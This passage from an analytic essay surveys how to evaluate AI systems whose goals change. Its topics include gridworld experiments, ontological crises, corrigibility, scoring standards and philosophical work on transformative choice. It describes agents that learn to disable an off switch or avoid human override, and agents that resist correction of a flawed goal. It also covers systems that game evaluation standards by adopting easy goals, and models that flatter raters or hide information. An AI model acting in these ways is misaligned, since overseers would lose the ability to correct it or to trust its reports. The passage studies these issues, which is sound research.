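Real programs also have to learn what a change will do to them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of this. The agent walks across a grid to a piece of gold, which is worth 50 points and ends the game. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky, which is worth 5 points but raises its *exploration rate* to 0.9, so that it moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to learn to walk around the flask.

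The whisky changes the agent's policy but not its goal, since the gold is still worth 50 points. So this tests whether an agent avoids damaging itself, which is half of what Omohundro's argument requires. Hibbard's rule about ties wouldn't cover this case, because an agent that ignores the whisky's effects would count drinking it as a gain of 5 points, not a tie.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* compares two standard learning methods. Q-learning estimates the value of a situation by assuming that the agent will make the best possible moves from there on. It therefore values drinking the whisky and then walking straight to the gold at 55 points, compared with 50 for the gold alone (ignoring the cost of each step). This is close to the ignorant value function. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the moves the agent actually makes, including its stumbles, so it learns to avoid the flask. The paper attributes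 the difference to a general distinction between *off-policy* methods such as Q-learning, which learn about the best policy while following another, and *on-policy* methods such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong. They study agents whose executed actions can differ from the ones they chose, whether because of whisky, a broken motor or human intervention. Sarsa's updates use the agent's next action, which programmers can take to be either the action executed or the action the policy chose. Sarsa takes the modification into account if they use the executed action, but if they use the chosen one, it ignores the modification as Q-learning does, even though it is still an on-policy method. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward,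 such as evolution strategies, respond most fully. They can favour policies that avoid modified situations and policies that work around the modification where it occurs.

Whether a learning program will avoid damaging itself can depend on one line of its update rule. Langlois and Everitt also show that a method that learns to avoid the whisky because it makes the agent's moves unreliable will, for the same reason, learn to avoid a human who overrides its moves, perhaps by hiding or by disabling the off switch. A method that ignores modifications leaves the off switch alone, but it also lets the agent drink the whisky.

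Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later gave four language models the same test, presenting the grid as text with a list of possible moves but no description of the goal or the rewards. The models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45, and they describe the task as nearly solved. The highest average is a little suspicious, because walking around the whisky earns 44 in a later version of the game. If the rewards are the same in both versions, an average of 47.9 would mean that the model sometimes drank the whisky and still reached the gold.

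Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, ran that later version with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. He described the flask only as an "item" worth 5 points and placed it on the direct path to the gold. The models planned all their moves in advance. With fixed instructions, both took the item and typically scored about 1 point, or −4 on Gallego's safety measure, which doesn't count the bonus. Asking them to reason step by step made no difference. But when a model could look back on three attempts and write rules for its next ones, it learned from the low reward, without any warnings, to avoid the item and scored 44.

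The models that failed had no way of knowing what the item did. Everitt and colleagues assume an agent has this kind of knowledge, and the models needed only three attempts to gain it. But the game makes learning unusually easy, because the damage shows up immediately and each attempt starts with an undamaged agent. An agent that permanently rewrites its own goal doesn't get a second attempt, and by the time it could learn from the result, it would be judging that result by its new goal.

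### Goals that refer to things the agent no longer believes in

An agent may also lose its goal without rewriting it, by learning more about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. Its utility function now refers to things that its model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things and states in an agent's model of the world.

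To solve this, De Blanc looks for a rule that translates each state in the new model into a state in the old one, or a mixture of several, so that the old utility function can score it. He also looks for a rule in the opposite direction. The two rules work well if the agent can translate a state into the other model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as it would have got without translating.

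He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for the best translation from random starting points and found several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched the new cells to the old ones as follows:

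| New cell | Matching old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the new corridor corresponds to the right-hand end of the old one, so the agent goes where most people would expect. But suppose its goal had been to stay in the left half of the corridor, in cell 1 or 2. After the translation, the new cells are worth 1, 1, about 0.5, 0 and 0. The middle cell half satisfies the goal, which no cell could do under the original goal. The agent could be said to have kept its goal whether it avoided the middle cell or stood in it. An evaluator has no fact to decide between these readings, because the original goal didn't cover a cell that nobody knew existed. This is the first kind of failure described at the beginning, in which a term of the definition has no settled value.

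De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it takes too much computation for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. A system that gives itself new sensors violates that last assumption.

One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, as AIXI's designer does with reward, because percepts stay the same when the agent's theory of the world changes. Everitt and colleagues also define utility over histories of actions and percepts, so the crisis can't occur in their model and their theorem doesn't cover it. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about the world, not about an agent's inputs, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

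Hibbard takes the opposite approach and defines utility in terms of the model the agent learns. The designer provides a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for a match in its model. Hibbard concedes that it may find none, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He expects this to be manageable for agents built for the physical world, since designers know roughly what such an agent will find there. That seems right for John Smith's health but less convincing for goals that depend on concepts people still argue about.

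### When people don't want the goal to last

A system that reliably kept its first goal would be easier to evaluate, but it could still cause problems for its owner. Everitt and colleagues list three ways realistic agents cause problems, all of which follow from the property that makes Theorem 16 true.

Realistic agents may stop exploring. An agent needs to try unfamiliar actions now and then, or it may never discover that its picture of the world is wrong. Programmers often build this in by making the agent act at random some of the time. But a realistic agent will usually estimate that random actions are a waste, so it has a reason to delete the code that produces them. It would keep its goal, but it might pursue that goal badly forever because of a mistake it can no longer discover.

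Goals that the agent is still learning are another problem. Suppose a robot serves drinks to an owner who has a 60% chance of preferring coffee and a 40% chance of preferring tea, and it could find out which by watching her. Its current utility function rewards serving coffee, but further learning would overwrite that function. The robot then expects a score of 1 per day if it stops learning now, but only 0.6 if it continues, because there is a 40% chance that it will end up serving tea. A realistic agent would therefore switch off its own learning.

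The result is different if the function is "serve whatever she prefers". The robot's expected utility is then 1 if it goes on learning and 0.6 if it stops and serves coffee every day. Daniel Dewey's proposal for learning goals works this way. According to Hibbard, Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions and adjusts the probability of each as it observes more. The rule for combining them never changes, so the agent can keep that rule and still change which drink it serves. The evaluator should treat the rule as the goal and the choice of drink as something the agent has learned.

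The hardest problem is a goal that was wrong from the beginning. If the designers made a mistake in the first utility function, they will want to correct it, and a realistic agent will resist because the correction scores badly under its current function. Researchers call an agent that accepts such corrections *corrigible*. The ignorant agent is easier to correct because it sees no difference between being rewritten and being left alone, but a harmful rewrite is just as easy to make. Similarly to the realistic agent, an evaluator who scores every version by the first goal would record a successful correction as a loss of intelligence. To record it as an improvement, they would need a different standard.

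## Choosing a standard of success when goals change

To score a system that has changed its goal, an evaluator can use the goal it started with, the goal it held at each moment, the goal it ended with, or a weighted mixture of these. The evaluator can instead use someone else's goals, such as the designer's. This choice can determine which of two systems ranks higher.

### One record, several scores

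Take a system that works for ten periods. In each period, an observer measures how fully it achieves two goals, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 1. For four periods it pursues A, and scores 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. Then it switches to B, and for the remaining six periods it scores 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. Call it the switcher. Its average score is:

- by its first goal, (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.38
- by the goals it held at the time, (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.86
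- by its final goal, (4 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.62

A rival, the keeper, has goal A throughout and scores 0.7 on it in every period, so it gets 0.70 by all three standards. Another system, the idler, scores 0.8 on A for four periods, then adopts the goal "whatever happens" and stops working, so its score on A drops to 0.

| Standard, applied to each system's own goals | Switcher | Keeper | Idler |
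|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Goal held at the time | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Final goal | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Equal mixture of first and final goals | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The idler does well here because the evaluator judges each system by its own goals. If the evaluator applies the idler's goals to every system, the idler's advantage disappears. Every system satisfies "whatever happens" perfectly, so on an equal mixture of A and "whatever happens", the keeper gets 0.85 and the idler still gets 0.66.

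An evaluator who wants to compare systems should therefore use the same goals for all of them and state how much each goal counts. Suppose the keeper scores 0.2 on B in every period. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the switcher gets 0.38w + 0.62(1 − w) and the keeper gets 0.70w + 0.20(1 − w). These scores are equal when w is about 0.57. The evaluator can therefore report that the switcher ranks higher for anyone who gives A a weight below about 0.57, without having to defend a particular weight.

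These figures are comparable only if 0.9 on B is as much of an achievement as 0.9 on A. If the evaluator halves every score on B because B is easy, the switcher's 0.86 falls to 0.59 and the keeper overtakes it. The record of what the systems did doesn't show how much a score on one goal is worth relative to the other, so the evaluator has to decide.

### What each standard rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for an AI assistant whose user changes their mind, sometimes because of the assistant. The changing goals are the user's rather than the system's, but most of the reasoning carries over. In the main example, a recommender system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob doesn't want this, and he rates the first step at −100. Once it has happened, he likes it and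 rates each further step at +100.

If we judge the system by Bob's first goal, it should leave him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the system meets him, it scores well by the same standard for keeping him in those beliefs, and even for pulling him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Similarly, if we judge a system that changes its own goal by its first goal, correcting that goal always looks like a failure. A developer can also exploit this standard by giving the system an easy first goal before the test starts.

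The first-goal standard doesn't always discourage change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. If success is judged by his first goal, an assistant should persuade him to become a poet and keep him from quitting, even though he would rate every later step at −10.

Scoring by the goal held at each moment rewards switching to goals that are easy to satisfy, although it seems fairer because it never judges anyone by a goal they have given up. The easiest goal to satisfy is "whatever happens". In Bob's case, the scores are −100, +100 and +100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step onwards. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that plans by this standard hedonistic.

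There is a reasonable case for judging success by the final goal, because people often understand what they wanted only when they look back. But this standard is even easier to game. Bob's first opinion no longer counts, so converting him becomes worthwhile after a single step. A system could also choose its goal after finishing the work. It could produce things at random for nine periods, then in the tenth adopt the goal of having produced exactly those things.

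A weighted mixture of the first and final goals reduces the benefit of this kind of cheating but doesn't rule it out. The idler scores 0.32 by its first goal and 1 by its final one. If each system is judged by its own goals, the idler overtakes the keeper once the final goal has more than about 56% of the weight.

If success is judged by the designer's goal, a system that can edit only itself cannot change the standard. The evaluator can also record a correction as an improvement. If the designer told both systems to move from A to B after the fourth period, then by the designer's instructions the switcher scores 0.86 and the keeper scores (4 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.40. The weakness of this standard is that a system may be able to influence the designer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that language models trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter the raters or hide information from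 them. And if the designer wanted the wrong thing, a system that does it well will still get a high score.

Carroll and colleagues propose accepting the assistant's influence only if, by every goal the person might come to have, the outcome is at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing. If we take the keeper's results as what would have happened without the switch, the switcher fails this test because it scores lower on A (0.38 against 0.70), even though it scores higher on B (0.62 against 0.20). A system could pass by learning to do better at B without getting worse at A. The test is hard to game, but it may forbid the assistant from doing anything at all, as it does in Bob's case.

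They conclude that all eight standards either encourage influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a change that seems desirable. Bob's numbers would also fit an assistant that talks him into taking up running, which he dreads at first and then enjoys. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone, and also needs to know how the person's preferences changed and what they changed to.

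### Choosing for a changed self

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for people who know that a decision will change what they value. In her 2006 essay *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that decision theory works only for ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works only for middle-sized objects. In *Opting*, she contrasts opting, a big decision that transforms the person who makes it, with converting and drifting. The ten-period scores would look the same in all three cases, but an evaluator may want to treat them differently, because a system that compared A with B before switching has made a choice, whereas one that moved from A to B through a series of small updates may never have considered B.

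L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds that people often can't know beforehand what their new life will be like. In one of her examples, a person can choose to become a vampire, and those who have done it may recommend it warmly, but they now have a vampire's tastes. According to Oxford University Press (2021), Paul argues that there may be no satisfactory reasons for making such a choice, at least on common assumptions, including some from standard decision theory. Unlike the person choosing, an evaluator can watch the system after the change and measure how well it does, but they must still decide whether to accept the standards the system has acquired.

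The vampires' advice has the same flaw as the final-goal standard. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed this flaw in a test for *nudges*, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. The test counts a nudge as legitimate if the people nudged approve of it. But as Pettigrew explains in a paper on nudges, people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values.

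Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who deliberately and gradually change their values. Someone who takes a classical music course may not enjoy the music yet, but they suspect it has something worth enjoying and want to become someone who hears it. Neither their old values nor their new ones explain this choice well, because the old ones give music little importance and they don't have the new ones yet. On Callard's account, the learner acts for a reason they know they only partly understand.

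If a machine could aspire in this way, the first-goal standard would be unfair, because the years of practice would count as a waste. But any system whose goals drift could claim afterwards that it had been aspiring all along. The evaluator should look for evidence from before the change, such as effort spent learning about goal B while the system was still getting most of its score from goal A.

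Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the most definite answer. He rejects the idea that a person's utilities never really change, which resembles the redescription argument that systems never really change their goals. He also rejects the idea that one utility function is the true one for everybody. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that someone facing a choice that may change their values, such as whether to adopt a child, should treat themselves as a group of selves with different values, like a committee whose members disagree. He says they should take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, and combine it with their present beliefs about what is likely to happen.

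One objection is that the answer can depend on how finely the person divides up the possible outcomes. Suppose a woman is thinking of emigrating, and staying is worth 4 to her both now and later. Moving is worth 4 to her present self if she finds a job abroad and 10 to her future self, and nothing to either without a job. Her present self thinks she has a 50% chance of finding one, while her future self will be more optimistic and say 90%. (The numbers are invented.)

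If she averages the two selves' overall valuations of moving, she gets (0.5 × 4 + 0.9 × 10) / 2 = 5.5, and she should move. If she first averages the value of each outcome and then applies her present beliefs, she gets 0.5 × (4 + 10) / 2 = 3.5, and she should stay. Pettigrew replies that she should average the values of outcomes described in enough detail to include everything any of her selves cares about. Here those outcomes are moving with a job and moving without one, so she should stay.

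This reply settles the example, but it's harder to apply to a system that redesigns itself. An evaluator can't list everything a later version will care about if that version will have concepts nobody has yet, as with the fifth cell in de Blanc's corridor. The weights also matter more for machines. A program may be able to write its future selves' utility functions, which a person can't easily do, and this gives it a reason to create selves that are easy to please.

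Even so, a mixture of present and possible future goals may be useful in designing an AI system. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies Pettigrew's view to an AI system whose utilities might change. An agent that also gives weight to the goal it would have after a correction has less reason to resist the correction than one that judges only by its present goal. It would also have less reason to resist a harmful change, so the evaluator would still need an independent standard to distinguish corrections from harmful changes.

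### Can revising a final goal be intelligent?

All these standards score a system against a goal. An evaluator might also want to give the system credit for changing its goal, as people do when someone abandons a foolish ambition. Whether that makes sense depends on whether intelligence includes choosing goals.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Its *orthogonality thesis* states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent system could, for example, devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom also borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom says the man may be irrational in some deeper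 sense but could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

The orthogonality thesis is weaker than it may sound. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the move from the mere possibility of an intelligent system with hostile goals to a stronger claim about how great the danger is. The thesis also allows systems to change their final goals. Bostrom expects agents to protect these goals in most cases, but he lists exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify the storage it takes up. It might also have had the goal of becoming compassionate from the start.

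In the first two exceptions, the agent changes its final goal because doing so serves its present one, much as the chess player accepted checkers to avoid being switched off. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives a similar case. A machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible agrees to preserve ecosystems instead, because its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine agrees and destroy it if the machine refuses.

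An evaluator can recognise a change of goals as intelligent under the standard definition by asking how well the system would have met its first goal without the change. The switcher scored 0.38 on goal A, compared with the keeper's 0.70. But if someone would have shut the switcher down after the fourth period for refusing to switch, it would have scored only 4 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.32 by keeping goal A. In that case, switching was the right choice even by goal A.

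In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) criticize the argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity because it will be beyond human control and could have any goal. They accept both premises but claim that the two rely on different notions of intelligence. To escape human control, a system needs *general* intelligence like a person's but greater. The claim that it could have any goal, known as the orthogonality thesis, holds only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal. A general intelligence could also reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do.

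Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They also imagine a superhuman program that plays Go. Supposedly it can work out that it won't win if someone switches it off, and that bribery would help, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

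The military example does little to show that intelligent agents revise their final goals. The general gives up the battle to win the war, so she changes an intermediate goal and keeps her final one, as Bostrom would expect. The question about the Go program is a stronger challenge. Häggström answers it by distinguishing between considering a thought and accepting it as true. The program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, all else being equal, and an intelligent system avoids believing false claims. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the program may accept the claim but not be motivated by it.

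Häggström says the program would care if there were objective moral facts, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical of them but doesn't rule them out, and he admits that much of his argument fails if they hold.

His reply has a second weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a very intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that protecting ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". This repeats the redescription argument, and Häggström concedes that his answer is a little circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. As before, an evaluator can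 do better by checking whether the longer description of the goal predicted anything before the switch.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues against the idea that an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world. His first argument is that the meaning of a goal depends on that understanding. Suppose a system has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into paperclip-shaped objects. Whether these objects are still paperclips depends on what the system thinks a paperclip is, and that can change as it learns. More precise wording doesn't solve the problem. A designer could specify the size of a paperclip in metres, but the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and seconds, and so relies on physical theories that might turn out to be wrong. People would face a similar puzzle if they were told to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists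 once believed burning things gave off.

This is a philosophical version of de Blanc's ontological crisis, and it means that even judging a system by its first goal is a less firm standard than it looks. The words "maximise paperclips" may stay the same while the behaviour that would satisfy them changes completely. Such a change shows that the system has reinterpreted its goal, not that it has chosen a better one. The evaluator can deal with this by deciding in advance whose understanding of the goal counts, for instance the designers' at the start of the test.

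Totschnig's other argument goes further. He says that a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seem valid in light of the values it recognises. Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but a system might fully understand that nothing justifies counting sand and still go on counting. To rule that out, he needs to show that seeing a goal as groundless removes the motive to pursue it, a claim close to the third of Häggström's disputed conditions.

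Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that real systems may well change their utility functions, but for more ordinary reasons. No system has a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly change its goal may still do so by accident. Many systems also accept an action that is good enough, like the agents Tětek and colleagues studied, or choose a safe option over a risky one with a better average result. The usual argument against changing the goal doesn't apply to these systems. None of these reasons makes the change intelligent, and an accidental change is a mistake by the system's own standard.

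Dennis also doubts that a system must be able to change its highest goal to be autonomous. She imagines a system whose highest goal is "serve humanity" and whose lower goal is "make paperclips". When the world has enough paperclips, the system switches to making something else. Most people would call it autonomous, even though its highest goal never changes.

In her example, a system that stops making paperclips fails if judged by the number it makes, but makes a good decision if judged by the higher goal. An evaluator who calls a goal revision wise must have a higher criterion like this in mind. Once they write it down, they can score the revision like any other action, using the standard definition with the criterion in place of the old goal. Müller and Cannon make a reasonable case that human intelligence includes reflecting on goals, but measuring that ability requires a criterion for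 telling good revisions from bad ones, and they don't provide one.

Experiments might show whether such a criterion exists. Häggström, following a suggestion by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a system's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. These paths can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and they all end in one place if objective morality moves every intelligent agent. An intermediate possibility is that they end at a limited number of places. Researchers could start many copies of a system with different goals, let them reflect, and see which goals they settle on. If the copies ended up with the same few goals, that would be some evidence for Totschnig, although systems that had learned from the same texts might agree for that reason alone.

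## Using a definition that does not start from a fixed goal

One way to avoid choosing a goal in advance is to look for goals that every reflective system would settle on. Another is to define intelligence without mentioning a fixed goal. Researchers have proposed several definitions that do this. For each one, an evaluator can ask whether they could use it to decide which of two systems is more intelligent, and whether using it would require a boundary, an observer or a standard of success that the definition doesn't mention.

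### Intelligence as the process that forms agents

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that Legg and Hutter's definition starts with an agent that has already formed. It assumes that the agent has a clear boundary, a goal and general abilities, and that it can discover its environment but not redefine it. Some process must first produce the boundary, the goal and the abilities, and Weinbaum and Veitas think this process may itself be intelligent. In their view, general intelligence begins with forming or finding a problem, well before solving one. They also point to agents that meet without knowing each other's goals, and whose goals take shape only as they interact.

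Weinbaum and Veitas reject as absurd the idea of getting around this with a "universal goal" that includes every possible goal, because any actions that serve some of these goals would work against others. Suppose the universal goal gives equal weight to winning at chess and losing at chess. Ignoring draws, a player who wins with probability p scores p on winning and 1 − p on losing, so every player averages 0.5, and no move is better than another until someone favors one of the goals.

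This is right about an agent that has to pursue every goal at once, but Legg and Hutter's agent meets each goal in a separate environment, where the rewards indicate what to do. A player who works out from the rewards whether to win or lose can score close to 1 in both environments, while one who always tries to win averages 0.5. So the formula can rank players without a universal goal. But it can't score a system before anyone has decided what earns reward, which is the case Weinbaum and Veitas care about.

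They instead define intelligence as the process through which agents, environments and goals come into being. They borrow the term *individuation* from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used it for the formation of individual things. One of their examples is an argument between two people. It may end in agreement or in a fight, and each point the two settle changes what they can argue about next. Another is a program that rewrites itself. Its code changes its data, but the code is also data, so each changes the other.

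In their model, many simple elements influence one another. Some influence each other more than they influence the rest, which creates a faint boundary around them. The boundary becomes firmer if interacting makes elements more likely to interact again, much as neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. The elements may eventually depend on each other to keep going. A system can preserve this mutual dependence while replacing its parts, so it changes little at each step but completely in the long run. Weinbaum and Veitas call this a *fluid identity*, a term that also fits a program that has rewritten itself a thousand times.

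They also sketch a measure:

Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P))

P is a population of elements. I(P), its *integration*, is the sum of the elements' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the whole, so it rises as the elements become more correlated. OC(P), its *operational complexity*, is meant to capture how many different things the whole can do. To calculate it, one splits the population in two in every possible way, averages the information the two parts share across all splits of the same size, and adds up the averages. Weinbaum and Veitas want both quantities because unconnected elements achieve nothing together and perfectly synchronised ones only repeat each other.

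They don't specify F, the function that combines the two, and the ranking can depend on it. Here are the values for four coins, each equally likely to show heads or tails:

| Four coins | Integration | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs, with the coins in each pair always matching | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four always matching | 3 | 2 |

If F multiplies the two numbers, the four matching coins score higher, 6 to 4.67. If F is I + 4 × OC, the two pairs score higher, 11.33 to 11. Weinbaum and Veitas mistakenly write that unconnected elements have the highest operational complexity. Their formula gives zero, as the first row shows, because unconnected elements share no information.

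An evaluator would also have to choose the elements (the coins or the atoms in them, for example) and a threshold for how distinct a cluster must be to count as an individual. The calculation now produces the boundary, but it needs these choices as inputs. The definition also contains a norm, since Weinbaum and Veitas treat coordination as intelligent and disorder as stupid.

They doubt that anyone can quantify individuation in general, and they admit that their measure ignores what the exchanged signals mean to the elements. They present their idea as a complement to the standard definition, not a replacement. The idea gives an evaluator a reason to ask how a system came to have its present boundary and goal. But they find limited intelligence in rivers and stars and consider evolution the best example of general intelligence, so it is hard to see how the idea would help anyone choose between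 two programs.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

The AI researcher Pei Wang's definition still assumes an agent, but not a fixed goal. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while it has insufficient knowledge and resources. This means the system has limited processing power and must respond in real time and accept information and tasks that its designers didn't foresee. AIXI doesn't qualify, because it has unlimited time to compute.

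In Wang's system, NARS, people supply the first goals and the system derives others from them using its beliefs. Suppose a robot's first goal is to keep a building warm. It believes that closed windows keep buildings warm, so it adopts the goal of closing the windows. The derived goal then competes for attention separately from the original, and the robot doesn't have time to keep checking whether one still serves the other. It may go on closing windows in summer, when the building is already too hot.

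Omohundro's argument for goal preservation implies that this drift is a defect a capable agent would fix. Wang considers it a normal consequence of insufficient resources. An agent that could always trace every derived goal back to its source would have more time and knowledge than his definition allows. His definition therefore suits a system whose goals drift, because the drift doesn't disqualify it.

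But to decide which of two such robots is more intelligent, the evaluator has to say what counts as adapting well, which brings back the original-goal and current-goal standards. The robot is failing in July if the standard is its original goal of a comfortable building, but doing perfectly if the standard is its current goal of closed windows.

Wang would reply that this confuses intelligence with skill. In his view, intelligence depends on how a system changes with experience, so a program with few skills can be more intelligent than an expert program that never learns. The distinction is reasonable, but it is more useful for deciding whether a system is intelligent in his sense than for measuring how intelligent it is. An evaluator could give two systems the same experience and computing time and see which improves more, but this test would be close to Chollet's efficiency measure, and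 someone would again have to pick the tasks.

NARS also has a fixed part, its rules of inference, although its beliefs and goals change. A system that rewrote those rules could still fit Wang's definition afterwards, but the evaluator couldn't identify one unchanging mechanism that had been adapting all along.

### Empowerment and plasticity

Two quantities from information theory avoid goals altogether. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. A car with a full tank has more of it than the same car with an empty one. Abel and colleagues, in their paper on plasticity, give the original definition as

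empowerment = max I(A; O)

where A is the agent's sequence of actions and O is the observation that follows. I(A; O), the *mutual information*, is the uncertainty about O minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows A. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions.

Suppose a robot has four buttons, and each opens a different door. If it presses one at random with equal probability, an onlooker has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which door will open. Knowing which button the robot pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. If two buttons open one door and the other two open another, there are only two possible outcomes and its empowerment is 1 bit. If the buttons do nothing, its empowerment is zero.

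Empowerment drops sharply when control is unreliable. Suppose a mouse can set a lamp to on or off, but half the time a fair coin flip sets the lamp instead. The lamp then matches the mouse's choice 75% of the time, but the mouse's empowerment is only about 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for full control.

*Plasticity* measures influence in the other direction, from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues define it with *directed information*, which measures how much the observations so far help predict the agent's next action, beyond what its earlier actions already predict, and adds up these amounts over every step. They generalise this quantity to relate any two stretches of time, such as January's observations and March's actions. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed timetable has zero plasticity.

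They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In a two-player poker game, for example, Alice's empowerment over Bob equals Bob's plasticity, because both measure how much Alice influences Bob. They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period can't add up to more than a limit that depends on the length of the period and the number of possible signals. If the agent's actions fully determine what it sees, its observations contain nothing new for it to react to.

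Either quantity can be used to rank two systems, but either can give an odd ranking. The program that learned to leave chalk marks had zero plasticity before its rewrite, because it always chose the left door. Afterwards its choices depended on whether the lamp was red or green, so its plasticity was 1 bit per round. But a program that read its marks backwards, and so always chose the wrong door, would also have a plasticity of 1 bit per round.

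Empowerment is no better at distinguishing competence from incompetence. Klyubin's version takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so the program controlling the robot makes no difference to the result. Abel and colleagues also allow a version for one particular agent. Under that version, a program that presses buttons at random in the room with four doors gets 2 bits, while one that always presses the button for the prize door gets zero because its action never varies.

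These measures still need a boundary. Abel and colleagues assume a fixed *interface*, meaning a list of possible actions and a list of possible observations. A system that gives itself a new arm changes both lists. When researchers use empowerment to drive an agent without a reward, they also introduce the norm that more control is better.

Abel and colleagues offer these quantities as an account of agency, not of intelligence. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both are above zero. In a deterministic environment, however, no system would meet this condition, because the environment could not have turned out differently and plasticity is therefore always zero. They suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs instead, since an agent that remembers only its last five observations may find even a deterministic world unpredictable.

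Another variant they mention looks more useful for systems that redesign themselves. It measures how much observations influence which policy an agent adopts. A program that rewrites itself on a fixed schedule, regardless of what it observes, would score zero. One that adopts a different policy for each of four equally likely test results would score 2 bits. An evaluator could use this measure to check whether a system's redesigns respond to evidence, but not whether they respond sensibly.

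### Output that is novel but learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a system *open-ended* for an observer if it produces a sequence of things that the observer finds both novel and learnable. These things might be chess games, scientific papers or computer programs.

The observer tries to predict each item from the earlier ones, and a loss function says how wrong the prediction was. Output is novel if an observer who stops learning at some point finds later items harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence makes any given later item easier to predict. In this invented example, both conditions hold:

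| Items the observer has seen | Loss on item 20 | Loss on item 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 15 | 1 | 4 |

The rise in loss from left to right is novelty, and the fall from top to bottom is learnability. A sequence of fair coin tosses has neither, because its loss is the same everywhere. Excluding such noise is an advantage over measures that count it as creativity.

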